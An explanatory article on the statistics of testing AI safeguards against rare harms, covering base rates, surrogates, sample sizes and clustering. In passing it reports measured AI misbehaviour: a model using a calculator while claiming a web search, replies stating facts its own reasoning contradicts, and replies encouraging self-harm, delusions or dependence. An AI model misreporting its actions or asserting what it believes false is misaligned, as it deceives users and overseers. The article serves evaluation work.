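# Statistical power for detecting rare harms when testing AI safeguards

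## Why rare harms are hard to measure

A safeguard is any measure that a developer adds to an AI system to reduce harm. Examples are a filter that blocks requests for weapon designs, extra training that teaches a language model to refuse them, and a prompt that shows a crisis line's number to someone who writes about suicide. Researchers test safeguards with a method borrowed from medicine. They run the system with and without the safeguard and compare the number of harms. Statistical power is the probability that such a comparison detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. Power is often very low for AI safeguards because many of the harms occur in fewer than one in ten thousand interactions, so a test of ordinary size contains at most one or two.

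OpenAI ran into this problem in October 2025, when it changed ChatGPT to respond better to users in mental distress. It retrained the default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, widened access to crisis hotlines and rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that the conversations that raise safety concerns are extremely rare, and that even small differences in how it measures them can change the reported numbers significantly.

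A harm that occurs in very few messages can still happen many times a day on a heavily used service. OpenAI (2025) reported that ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that at this volume, users may encounter a one-in-a-million behaviour thousands of times a day. A tester who reads 10,000 of the same model's replies has about a 1% chance of seeing that behaviour at least once.

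### The terms of a trial

Suppose a company wants to know whether a crisis prompt reduces the number of replies that encourage self-harm. Each such reply counts as one event. The base rate, which is how often events occur without the safeguard being tested, is 1 in 50,000 interactions, where an interaction is one message and its reply. The company randomly divides its users into two groups, or arms, with the crisis prompt in the treated arm but not in the control arm.

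A base rate depends on the unit being counted. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a sevenfold difference within the same traffic. Both figures measure distress among users, and only a fraction of those cases would involve a harmful reply.

If the crisis prompt lowers the rate of harm from 2 to 1 per 100,000 interactions, it removes 50% of the harm (the relative reduction) and prevents 1 event per 100,000 interactions (the absolute reduction). Halving a harm that occurs once in 100 interactions is also a 50% relative reduction, but it prevents 500 times as many events in the same traffic. OpenAI announced that its update had cut undesired responses by 65% to 80%. Those are relative reductions, and the company did not publish the starting rates in live traffic, so outsiders cannot calculate how many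 undesired responses the update prevented.

### Counts of rare events

The usual model for counts of rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. It needs a single number, the expected count λ, which is the number of interactions multiplied by the rate. The probability of seeing exactly k events is then

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). In the example, 100,000 interactions at 1 in 50,000 give λ = 2. The formula puts the chance of no events at 13.5%, of exactly one at 27.1%, of exactly two at 27.1% and of three or more at 32.3%. An arm that "should" contain two events therefore contains none about one time in seven, with no safeguard at work.

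With 100,000 interactions in each arm, a crisis prompt that has no effect will still produce fewer events in the treated arm than in the control arm in about 40% of trials. If the prompt halves the harm, this happens in about 61% of trials. A lower count in the treated arm is therefore only weak evidence that the prompt halves the harm rather than having no effect.

The number of interactions enters the formula only through λ, so the strength of the evidence depends on the expected number of events. If the harm had occurred once in 100 interactions, the same 100,000 interactions would have contained about 1,000 events. A Poisson count typically varies by about the square root of its mean, here about 32, so chance would not plausibly explain a fall from 1,000 to 500. At a rate of 1 in 50,000, the company would have to observe 50 million interactions to collect 1,000 events.

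The model assumes that events are independent, but a single user in crisis may account for several events in one evening. Counts then vary more than the formula predicts, so a trial needs more data than the formula indicates.

A confidence interval expresses this scatter as a range of rates that fit the data. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Two events in 100,000 interactions give an interval from roughly 1 in 413,000 to 1 in 13,800, a thirtyfold range. With 100 events in 5 million interactions, the estimate is still 1 in 50,000, but the interval narrows to between 1 in 61,000 and 1 in 41,000. Liu and colleagues suggest that reliably estimating a probability of around 1 in 100,000 may take on the order of a million samples. That would yield about ten events, with an interval from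 4.8 to 18.4, which is enough to establish the rate's order of magnitude but hardly enough to tell whether a safeguard has halved it.

A trial can produce a false positive, in which an ineffective safeguard appears to work, or it can miss a real effect. Researchers set the chance of a false positive, conventionally at 5%, and then try to make the trial large enough for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

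The example falls far short of that. If the crisis prompt does nothing, each event is equally likely to occur in either arm. The chance that all of four events occur in the control arm is then 1 in 16, or about 6%, which is too high to rule out luck at the 5% level. With five events, the chance is 1 in 32, or about 3%, which is low enough. So even a prompt that eliminated the harm could pass the test only if the control arm had five or more events, which happens in about 5% of trials when λ = 2. For a prompt that halves the harm, the power is about 2%.

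Statistical power depends on the size of the effect, so a method may have high power to detect large effects and almost none to detect effects of the size anyone expects. The audit method in *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) looks for input features associated with a language model's errors. It confirms a planted pattern in about 80% of simulations only once the true difference reaches 36 or 37 percentage points in two of its test configurations, and 46 or 47 in another. The difference between rates of 1 and 2 per 100,000 is far smaller, at 0.001 percentage points.

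False positives also arise when a grader, which may be a person or a model, labels single interactions as harmful or harmless. The grader's false positive rate is the share of harmless interactions that it labels as harmful. A rate of 0.1% adds about 100 false alarms to the two real events in 100,000 interactions. OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

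### Three questions that need different amounts of data

Someone asking whether a system is safe may want to know how often the harm occurs, whether the safeguard lowers the rate, or whether the rate is below a set limit. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, works through all three questions for self-driving cars. Its benchmark is the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. The table gives the report's estimates of the miles needed to answer each question at 95% confidence and, for the comparison with human drivers, 80% power. The last column gives the number of deaths expected over those miles at the assumed rate.

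| Question | Miles of driving | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rate at most 1.09 per 100 million miles? | 275 million, with no death | 3 |
| What is the rate, to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 96 |
| Is the rate lower than that of human drivers, if it is really 20% lower? | 11 billion | 99 |

Checking whether a harm's rate is below a set limit takes by far the least testing. At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 275 million miles of driving would average about three deaths, so a record with none is good evidence that the rate is lower. A single death would mean that more miles were needed. Meeting the limit also doesn't show that a safeguard works, since a model that seldom misbehaves would pass without one.

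Estimating a harm's rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, however rare the harm is. The company with the crisis prompt would need 4.8 million interactions to expect that many.

Smaller effects take more data to detect. Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take 215 billion miles of driving to show that cars are 5% safer than human drivers, compared with 11 billion for a larger improvement. They stress that even these figures are too low, because they treat the human death rate as known exactly. A trial with a control arm has to measure both rates, so random variation in both counts adds uncertainty to the result.

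Testing whether a safeguard has made a language model's rare harms less frequent takes far more prompts than testing whether their rate is below a set limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a harm that occurs in 1% of replies. If 299 prompts produce no harmful reply, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Detecting a halving of the 1% rate with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts in each arm. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to check a limit of 1%, but it has only 22.6% power to detect a halving from that rate. A run on such a set with no harmful replies therefore does not prove that a new safeguard has improved the model.

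### Field trials, replays and prompt tests

In a field trial, the developer randomly assigns real users to the arms and counts events as people use the system. The trial captures the true mix of requests and what users do after the safeguard acts, but it leaves users in the control arm without a protection that may work.

In a replay, the developer takes recorded conversations, removes the old model's reply, has the new model or safeguard produce another, and counts the events among the new replies, which no user sees. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this method at OpenAI to forecast how often new models would misbehave after release, then checked the forecasts against live traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so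 a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be predicted as about 15 or 7. Some errors were much larger. For "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a web search, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and later found 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering may remove.

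Two limits of replay are harder to fix. The method regenerates only one reply, so it cannot show how a user would have responded. It also needs to observe as many events as any other counting method. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has an expected count of 0.1 in a million samples, so there is about a 90% chance of missing it entirely.

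Developers can get around the shortage of events by testing with prompts that are likely to provoke the harm. Failures become common enough to count, but their rate no longer describes ordinary use. Kaur shows that even a perfect score places no upper limit on the rate in deployment unless one assumes some link between the test prompts and real requests, since the harm may occur on requests that the test hardly covers. The measured rate also depends on the number of replies per prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it replied once to each, and 74% harmfully at least once when it replied 10,000 times to each.

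OpenAI's October 2025 update allows a rough comparison between a prompt test and live traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of unacceptable replies to difficult mental-health prompts fell from 72.7% to 7.4%, a relative reduction of 90%. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in live traffic. For emotional reliance, the reduction was 95% in the prompt test and about 80% in live traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the two figures were close, at 61% in the prompt test and 65% in live traffic. The criteria for a bad reply were probably not identical in the two settings, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the gap varies by topic, and for suicide and self-harm the reduction was larger in live traffic, so a developer cannot estimate the effect on real users by applying a fixed discount to a prompt-test result.

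## Choosing which harm to count and finding its base rate

A crisis prompt is meant to prevent suicide and self-injury, but the trials described so far counted replies. A trial can count user messages that signal risk, bad replies to those messages, or cases where the user then comes to harm. The choice determines how many events there will be and how closely they track suicide and self-injury.

### From a risky message to harm in a person's life

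Let m be the share of interactions that open with a risky message, r the share of those that get a bad reply, and c the share of bad replies that lead to harm. The rate of harm by this route is then

m × r × c

Each factor is smaller than one, so events become rarer at every step. They also take longer to observe. A classifier can flag a risky message as soon as the user sends it, and a grader can judge the reply moments later, but an injury may not occur for weeks and may leave no trace in the conversation. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A developer has no routine way to learn of such a death. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has procedures for handling safety concerns reported by users or third parties,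 but a count of those reports would miss unreported cases.

Suicide deaths would be a weak outcome for a trial, even with complete records. The American suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year, or 0.27 per 100,000 a week. In an arm of 10 million American users, we would expect about 27 suicides in a week, and chance alone typically moves such a count by about five. Most of these deaths would have nothing to do with a chatbot. A safeguard could prevent every death to which the chatbot contributed and still change the total by less than the random variation.

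Some harm shows up in conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had a model grade 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One of their categories, "reality distortion potential", covers replies that could give a user false beliefs, and its severe level includes replies that confirm a delusion. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on the false belief. Severe potential appeared in 76 of every 100,000 conversations and actual distortion in 48. The 48 include moderate cases, so dividing 48 by 76 would not give the chance that a severe case leads to harm. The researchers consider the 48 a likely lower bound, since people who act on bad advice may never return to say so.

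### Messages, conversations and users

As with psychosis and mania, the rate of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT depends on the unit: OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025). At about 2.5 billion messages a day, that is roughly 22 messages per user per week. If every message had the same independent chance p of showing such signs, the share of users with at least one among n messages would be

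1 − (1 − p)^n

If each message independently had a 0.03% chance of showing the signs (p = 0.0003) and each user sent 22 messages a week (n = 22), 0.66% of users would show them in a given week. That is more than four times the reported share of 0.15%, so the signs cluster in a small number of people. Among a million users, about 6,600 messages a week would show the signs, but they would come from only 1,500 users. Counting users instead of messages therefore raises the base rate from 0.03% to 0.15%, but leaves fewer events to count in the same traffic.

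OpenAI's figures for suicide don't allow the same calculation. The company found explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent among 0.15% of weekly users, and explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent in 0.05% of messages. The message figure uses a broader definition as well as a different unit. Like the figures for psychosis, both count signs of risk in users rather than bad replies.

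In a trial that assigns users to arms at random, the safest unit for measuring harm is usually the user. Random assignment fixes the number of users in each arm, but the safeguard can change the number of messages they send. Suppose gentler replies lead people to write twice as many messages while the number of harmful replies stays the same. The rate per message would halve, although nobody would be safer. A rate per user over a fixed period, such as a week, avoids this problem.

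A trial that grades only the first reply to a risky message would also miss any failure that came later in the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. In Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 1.4% of single messages that involved clear risk and in 14% of multi-turn scenarios. The tests used different prompts and criteria, so conversation length may explain only part of the gap.

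### Published base rates

Williams and colleagues published data on how often the replies themselves were bad in the live ChatGPT traffic they used to check their forecasts. The table lists their March 2026 results for GPT-5.4 alongside figures from OpenAI's October 2025 post and from Sharma and colleagues.

| Event | Unit | Rate per 100,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users | 150 | OpenAI |
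| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent | Messages | 50 | OpenAI |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | Conversations | about 330 | Sharma and colleagues |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | Conversations | 76 | Sharma and colleagues |
| Unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide | Replies | 3.7 | Williams and colleagues |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | Replies | 5.2 | Williams and colleagues |
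| Encouraging harmful dependence on the chatbot | Replies | 32.1 | Williams and colleagues |
| Fabricated facts | Replies | 322.3 | Williams and colleagues |
| Signs that a user's beliefs became distorted | Conversations | 48 | Sharma and colleagues |
| Signs that a user took actions against their own values | Conversations | 18 | Sharma and colleagues |

Rates vary widely among kinds of bad replies. At these rates, a developer would expect 100 fabricated facts in about 31,000 replies but would need 2.7 million replies to expect 100 cases of unsafe assistance with self-harm. A reply counts as fabricating a fact only if it presents something as true although the model's private reasoning indicates that it is not, so a grader who cannot read that reasoning would be counting a different event.

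GPT-5.4's lower rate for self-harm may be due to chance. Its rate was 3.7 per 100,000 replies, compared with 5.0 to 5.6 for the three earlier GPT-5 models. In a sample of about 700,000 conversations, that is only about 26 replies, and the 95% interval runs from 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. This interval includes the 5.0 measured for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

A change in method can move a base rate much further than a change of model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that 56 of every 100,000 replies would violate the company's harassment policy. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) estimated 8.6 per 100,000 for the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had changed its simulation method in between, and it warns against comparing the new figures with the April estimates. When it simulated both models with the July method, it found no significant difference in harassment.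 A trial therefore needs a base rate measured with its own grader, on its own kind of traffic.

The base rate also needs to be measured with the existing safeguards switched on. The April estimate describes the model alone, and OpenAI expected fewer violations in real use because other safeguards act on the model's replies. A team testing an additional filter would overestimate the number of events in its control arm if it planned around the 56.

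Rates also vary by topic and over time. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for at least one of their three kinds of distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of traffic. A trial limited to personal topics would collect events much faster, but its result would apply only to those topics. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for a single model often varied more from week to week than the rate changed from one model to the next. Last month's rate is therefore useful for planning a trial but a poor substitute for a concurrent control arm.

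The failure rate on difficult prompts cannot substitute for a missing rate in live traffic. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on difficult prompts about sexual content involving minors fell from 8.7% to 0.9%, while the rate in live traffic fell only from 9.4 to 7.2 per 100,000 replies. None of the four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 failed on the difficult prompts about extremism, but graders found violations by all of them in live traffic.

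### When a more frequent event can stand in for the harm

Because deaths and injuries are hard to count, nearly every trial of an AI safeguard will rely on a surrogate outcome, a more frequent or earlier event counted in place of the harm that matters. The rate of bad replies is one such surrogate. Counting a surrogate is justified if the safeguard changes the real harm by changing the surrogate and has no important effect on that harm in any other way.

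Let s be the rate of the surrogate event, c the chance that one such event leads to harm, and b the rate of harm that arises in other ways. The total rate of harm is

s × c + b

Halving s halves the first term if c and b stay the same. A filter that catches clumsy bad replies and misses persuasive ones would lower s but raise c, because the remaining replies would be more dangerous on average. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice gave a stricter version of the condition, which requires that among people with the same value of the surrogate, the risk of harm is the same in both arms.

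The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the best-known case in which this condition failed. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The trial tested whether suppressing them saved lives. Each patient first tried the drugs, and only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% were randomised, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone being compared. The researchers then gave 755 patients the drug that had suppressed their extra beats, encainide or flecainide, and gave 743 a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

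The usual explanation is that the drugs suppressed the minor extra beats but could also provoke fatal rhythms. In the formula, s fell but b rose by more. A trial that counted only extra beats would have needed few patients and made the drugs look like a success. The treatment was based on a correct observation, that people with more extra beats died more often, but it did not follow that suppressing the beats would keep them alive.

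Hy's law, named after the American liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman, is a surrogate that works. It helps drug developers to predict liver failure, which may affect only one patient in 10,000 and so may never appear in a trial of a few thousand. A patient meets the definition if three things hold:

- A blood test shows liver enzymes at three or more times the upper limit of normal.
- Bilirubin, a waste product that the liver clears from the blood, is above twice its upper limit, without signs of a blocked bile duct.
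- Doctors can find no other cause, such as viral hepatitis.

Roughly one in ten such patients dies or needs a transplant. In a Swedish series published in 2005, the figure was 12.7% among 409 patients with this type of drug-induced jaundice.

Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, shows how the prediction works. Among 2,510 patients who took it in trials before approval, none developed liver failure, but two had both high liver enzymes and jaundice. That is about 1 in 1,250, and dividing by ten gives a predicted rate of severe liver injury of about 1 in 12,500. At that rate the trials would have contained 0.2 severe cases on average, so seeing none was not reassuring. Two cases give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 100,000 even if the one-in-ten ratio is exact. The drug went on sale in the United States in 1997. Doctors then reported dozens of cases of liver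 failure, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2000.

High liver enzymes combined with high bilirubin predict liver failure because they are signs of its early stage. Enzymes leak out of damaged liver cells, and bilirubin builds up once too many cells have failed for the liver to do its work. High enzymes alone are far more common and predict much less. Tacrine, an early Alzheimer's drug, raised enzymes above three times the normal limit in about a quarter of patients but seldom caused severe injury. Hy's law warns that a drug is dangerous, but it does not establish that a treatment that lowers bilirubin would prevent liver failure. A developer who wants to show that a safeguard prevents harm has to make this second, harder kind of claim.

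A company's new crisis prompt might double the number of users it refers to a helpline. This would show a fall in suicides only if several other things were true. The extra referrals would have to reach people at risk, but some could come from a lower threshold for showing the prompt, which would also refer people who aren't. Anthropic's classifier, for example, shows a banner with crisis resources in response to fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. Some of the people referred would have to contact the helpline, and the contact would have to make them less likely to die. The prompt would also have to do no harm in other ways, such as leading users to stop disclosing how they feel or to move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. A trial that counts referrals would also record a success when the model refers a user to a helpline but gives a harmful answer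 fifty messages later.

Alerts to other people raise the same problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that can notify a friend or relative when automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern about self-harm. Notifications are easy to count, but the count leaves out alerts that should have been sent and weren't. According to Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, it is not known how long OpenAI's similar alerts for parents take to arrive or how often the system fails to send them. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covers a report that found such failures.

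Referrals and alerts are still worth recording to check that the safeguard is operating. If a crisis prompt does not increase referrals to people at risk, it is unlikely to prevent deaths through referral. Unsafe replies anywhere in the conversation are a better main outcome because they are closer to the harm and include late failures that a referral count misses. The trial report should state that the link between unsafe replies and injury is still an assumption.

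### Writing the definition before the trial

Researchers need to define the outcome before seeing the data, because otherwise they can pick whichever one happened to improve. For the crisis prompt, the outcome might be the share of users assigned to each arm who, within 28 days of assignment, receive at least one reply that gives instructions for self-harm, encourages it or discourages the user from seeking help. This definition specifies the event, the unit and the period, and it counts a user with ten such replies once. It also includes everyone assigned to an arm, whether or not they saw the prompt. Comparing only the users who saw the prompt with the whole control arm would be misleading, because the prompt appears to people who are already at higher risk.

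The wording of a harm's definition needs a pilot test, which can expose ambiguous cases while the definition can still be changed safely. Before analysing about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025, Anthropic tested its definitions in two pilot studies on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It revised them until human and model labels agreed more than 80% of the time.

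Williams and colleagues set a good example of preregistration. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, they registered their categories, their statistical tests and a measurement window from 7 to 21 days after release. They improved their simulation after the release but filed the new predictions before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. They later found they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured their method. Because the original figures were on record, readers can see what the correction changed.

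A definition may also combine several harms into a composite outcome, which counts an event whenever any of them occurs. This increases the number of events. In GPT-5.4's live traffic, unsafe assistance with self-harm occurred in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, reinforcement of delusions in 5.2 and encouragement of dependence in 32.1. If no reply falls into more than one category, the composite rate is 41 per 100,000, eleven times the rate for self-harm alone.

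However, the most common harm dominates a composite result, and it is often the least severe. A safeguard that eliminated unsafe assistance with self-harm would lower this composite by only 9%. A safeguard that halved encouragement of dependence but doubled unsafe assistance with self-harm would lower it by 30%, and the trial would count as a success.

Publishing each component separately makes such a reversal visible, though the rare components will have wide intervals. Another remedy is to weight events by severity. If one self-harm event counts as much as ten of the others, the safeguard in the last example makes the composite 28% worse instead of 30% better. Weighting has its own price, because a few heavily weighted events then drive the total. For independent events with rates λ and weights w, the precision of the weighted total is that of a plain count of

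(Σ wλ)² / Σ w²λ

events. Here that comes to 13.6 per 100,000 replies instead of 41, so the weighted composite needs about three times as much traffic for the same relative precision. No statistical rule can determine whether ten is the right weight. The team has to settle it before the trial, since the choice alone can turn the same data from a success into a failure.

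## Calculating how many interactions a randomized trial needs

Once a team has defined its outcome and measured the base rate, it can calculate how large a trial must be. The earlier crisis-prompt trial, with 100,000 interactions in each arm and a base rate of 1 in 50,000, had about a 2% chance of detecting a halving. To raise that chance to 80%, the company would need about 2.4 million interactions in each arm. The required size depends on the measured base rate and on three values the team chooses, which are the reduction it wants to be able to detect, the power and the accepted chance of a false positive. It is sensible to choose the smallest reduction that would justify keeping the safeguard, because a trial sized for a larger effect will often miss it.

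### From two rates to a sample size

Let p1 be the probability that an interaction in the control arm contains an event, p2 the same probability in the treated arm, and n the number of interactions in each arm. Assume for the moment that interactions are independent. The observed rate in an arm then varies around its true value with variance p(1 − p)/n. Subtracting one independent quantity from another adds their variances, so the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error (the typical size of its random variation) of

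SE = √{[p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n}

If the safeguard does nothing, the difference follows a bell-shaped normal distribution around zero and lands more than 1.96 standard errors away in 5% of trials. The team therefore treats a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 SE in either direction. If the safeguard works, the difference varies around p1 − p2 instead. About 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean, so the trial has 80% power when the true difference is 0.84 SE beyond the threshold:

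p1 − p2 = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of interactions in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and n rises by about a third.

This test is two-sided, so it can also detect whether the safeguard made the harm more common. The heart drugs that killed patients are a reason to check for that. A one-sided test replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and needs less data, which is why Kaur gets 3,679 prompts per arm to detect a halving from 1%, while the two-sided formula gives about 4,670.

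### About 71 events to detect a halving

For a rare harm, 1 − p is so close to 1 that it drops out of the formula. If the safeguard halves a base rate of p, then p1 = p and p2 = p/2. The bracket becomes 1.5p, the squared difference becomes p²/4, and dividing one by the other gives 6/p. Multiplying by 2.8², or about 7.85 before rounding, gives

n ≈ 47/p

With 47/p interactions in each arm, the expected number of events is 47 in the control arm and 23.5 in the treated arm. The total is about 71 whatever the base rate. For a relative reduction of d, the same steps give

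n ≈ 7.85 × (2 − d) / (d² × p)

A 20% reduction (d = 0.2) therefore needs about 353/p interactions per arm, which is 7.5 times as many as a halving.

| Base rate | Interactions per arm to detect a 50% reduction | Interactions per arm to detect a 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,670 | 35,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 353,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 471,000 | 3.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 35 million |
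| Expected events in both arms together | about 71 | about 636 |

A safeguard added to several others may remove only a modest share of the remaining harm, in which case the last column applies.

Power depends on the number of events rather than the number of interactions whenever the outcome is rare. Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, tested whether a measurement was related to a rare event, holding the number of events at 100 while raising the total sample from 200 to 2,000. Power levelled off well below 100% because the additional observations contained no events.

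Most published field tests of chatbot features are far too small to measure rare harms, usually because they were designed for something else. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a tool that warns people when a chatbot's reply seems overconfident, flattering or manipulative. Its field study had 45 users and looked mainly at their awareness of such risks, which every participant could report on. If each user had sent 1,000 messages, a harm with a base rate of 5 per 100,000 would have occurred about twice. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compares versions of a software agent using at least 150 labels per version. That can be enough for user ratings on a five-point scale, but 150 interactions would almost certainly contain no rare harms.

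### Large reductions and the exact test

For a 90% reduction, the formula gives about 10.7/p interactions per arm, so the expected counts are 10.7 events in the control arm and 1.1 in the treated arm. A normal distribution poorly describes a count that averages 1.1, because the count cannot fall below zero and equals zero in about a third of trials.

The normal approximation's inaccuracy at small counts matters most when the team analyses the results. Suppose a trial with equal arms records four events, all in the control arm. The difference between the arms, measured in standard errors, is roughly the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their total, here 4/√4 = 2. This exceeds 1.96, so the result would count as significant at the 5% level under the normal approximation. But if the safeguard had no effect, all four events would fall in the same arm 12.5% of the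 time, well above the 5% threshold.

An exact test avoids the approximation by starting from the total number of events, t. If both arms have the same traffic and the counts are Poisson, each event falls in the treated arm with probability

π = p2 / (p1 + p2) = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

The number of treated events then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in t tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability π. For a safeguard with no effect π is 1/2, for one that halves the harm it is 1/3, and for one that removes 90% it is 1/11. The base rate cancels out, so an error in estimating it cannot bias the test. To obtain a two-sided p-value, the team doubles the probability of seeing that few treated events or fewer if π were 1/2. If all the events fall in the control arm, five events give a p-value of 6.25% and six give 3.1%, so a two-sided trial needs at least six events to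 reach significance at the 5% level.

With nine events in total, a safeguard passes the test only if at most one event is in the treated arm. A safeguard that removes 90% of the harm passes 81% of the time. With ten events the limit is still one, so the power falls to 77%. With twelve events the limit rises to two and the power to 91%. In a trial with a fixed amount of traffic, the total number of events varies by chance. When power is averaged over that variation, reaching 80% takes about 10.9/p interactions per arm, or an expected total of 12 events. The ordinary formula's 10.7/p is therefore close enough for planning. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a team could detect a 90% reduction with about 1.1 million interactions per arm, less than a quarter of the number needed to detect a 50% reduction.

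### Several events from one user

If a harm occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies, which is about GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe assistance with self-harm, a trial needs about 940,000 interactions per arm to detect a halving of that rate. This calculation assumes that all interactions are independent, but they are not, because a person in crisis may receive several bad replies.

The design effect is the factor by which the required sample grows because of this resemblance. If each user has m interactions and the correlation between any two interactions of the same user is ρ, then

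design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 interactions per user and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The trial then needs about 1.8 million interactions per arm, from about 92,000 users.

A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, but for a rare event it is strong. It means that if one of a user's interactions is an event, each of the others has roughly a 5% chance of being one too, a thousand times the base rate. The 19 others then contain 0.95 further events on average. So 1.95 is the number of events that a typical event's user has in total, and a team can estimate it from past logs. If k is the number of events a user had, then

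design effect ≈ Σk² / Σk

where each sum runs over all users.

Squaring k gives heavy users a great deal of influence. Suppose a trial of a useless safeguard records 100 events, of which 60 come from 60 different users and 40 from one person. The design effect is (60 + 1,600)/100 = 16.6, so the 100 events carry about as much information as six independent ones. If the 60 users split evenly and the heavy user is assigned to the control arm, that arm has 70 events and the safeguard arm has 30, a difference due entirely to the random assignment of one person. An analysis that treated the events as independent would put the chance of so large a difference at less than 1 in 10,000.

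Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found an extreme design effect in public chat logs while studying whether users stop writing after a model refuses a request. In one sample of 29,936 GPT-3.5 conversations, a refusal seemed to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue. That result would have been statistically significant if the conversations had been independent. Allowing for repeated conversations from the same users made the standard error 6.55 times as large, which corresponds to a design effect of about 43. The 95% interval then ran from −5.9 to +22.2 points, so it was unclear whether refusals made users more or less likely to continue. The sample had 10,130 users, or about three conversations each. If every user had contributed equally, the design effect could not have exceeded three, so a small group of users with many conversations each probably accounts for much of it. The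 logs come from free research services that attract enthusiasts and testers, and a consumer product might have a much smaller design effect.

Removing one person from a small dataset can also overturn its findings. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) analyzes 202 conversations from four users. Treating every turn as independent produced 67 apparently significant relationships between pairs of measurements. Only 35 remained significant after allowing for correlation within conversations, and 26 after resampling whole users. Without the most active user, 40 relationships looked significant and 13 held up.

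When some users have far more interactions than others, the simple formula underestimates the design effect even if ρ is right. The usual correction multiplies m by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of interactions per user divided by the mean. If users in the example average 20 interactions with a standard deviation of 40, the corrected m is 100 and the design effect is 5.95, so the trial would need 5.6 million interactions per arm.

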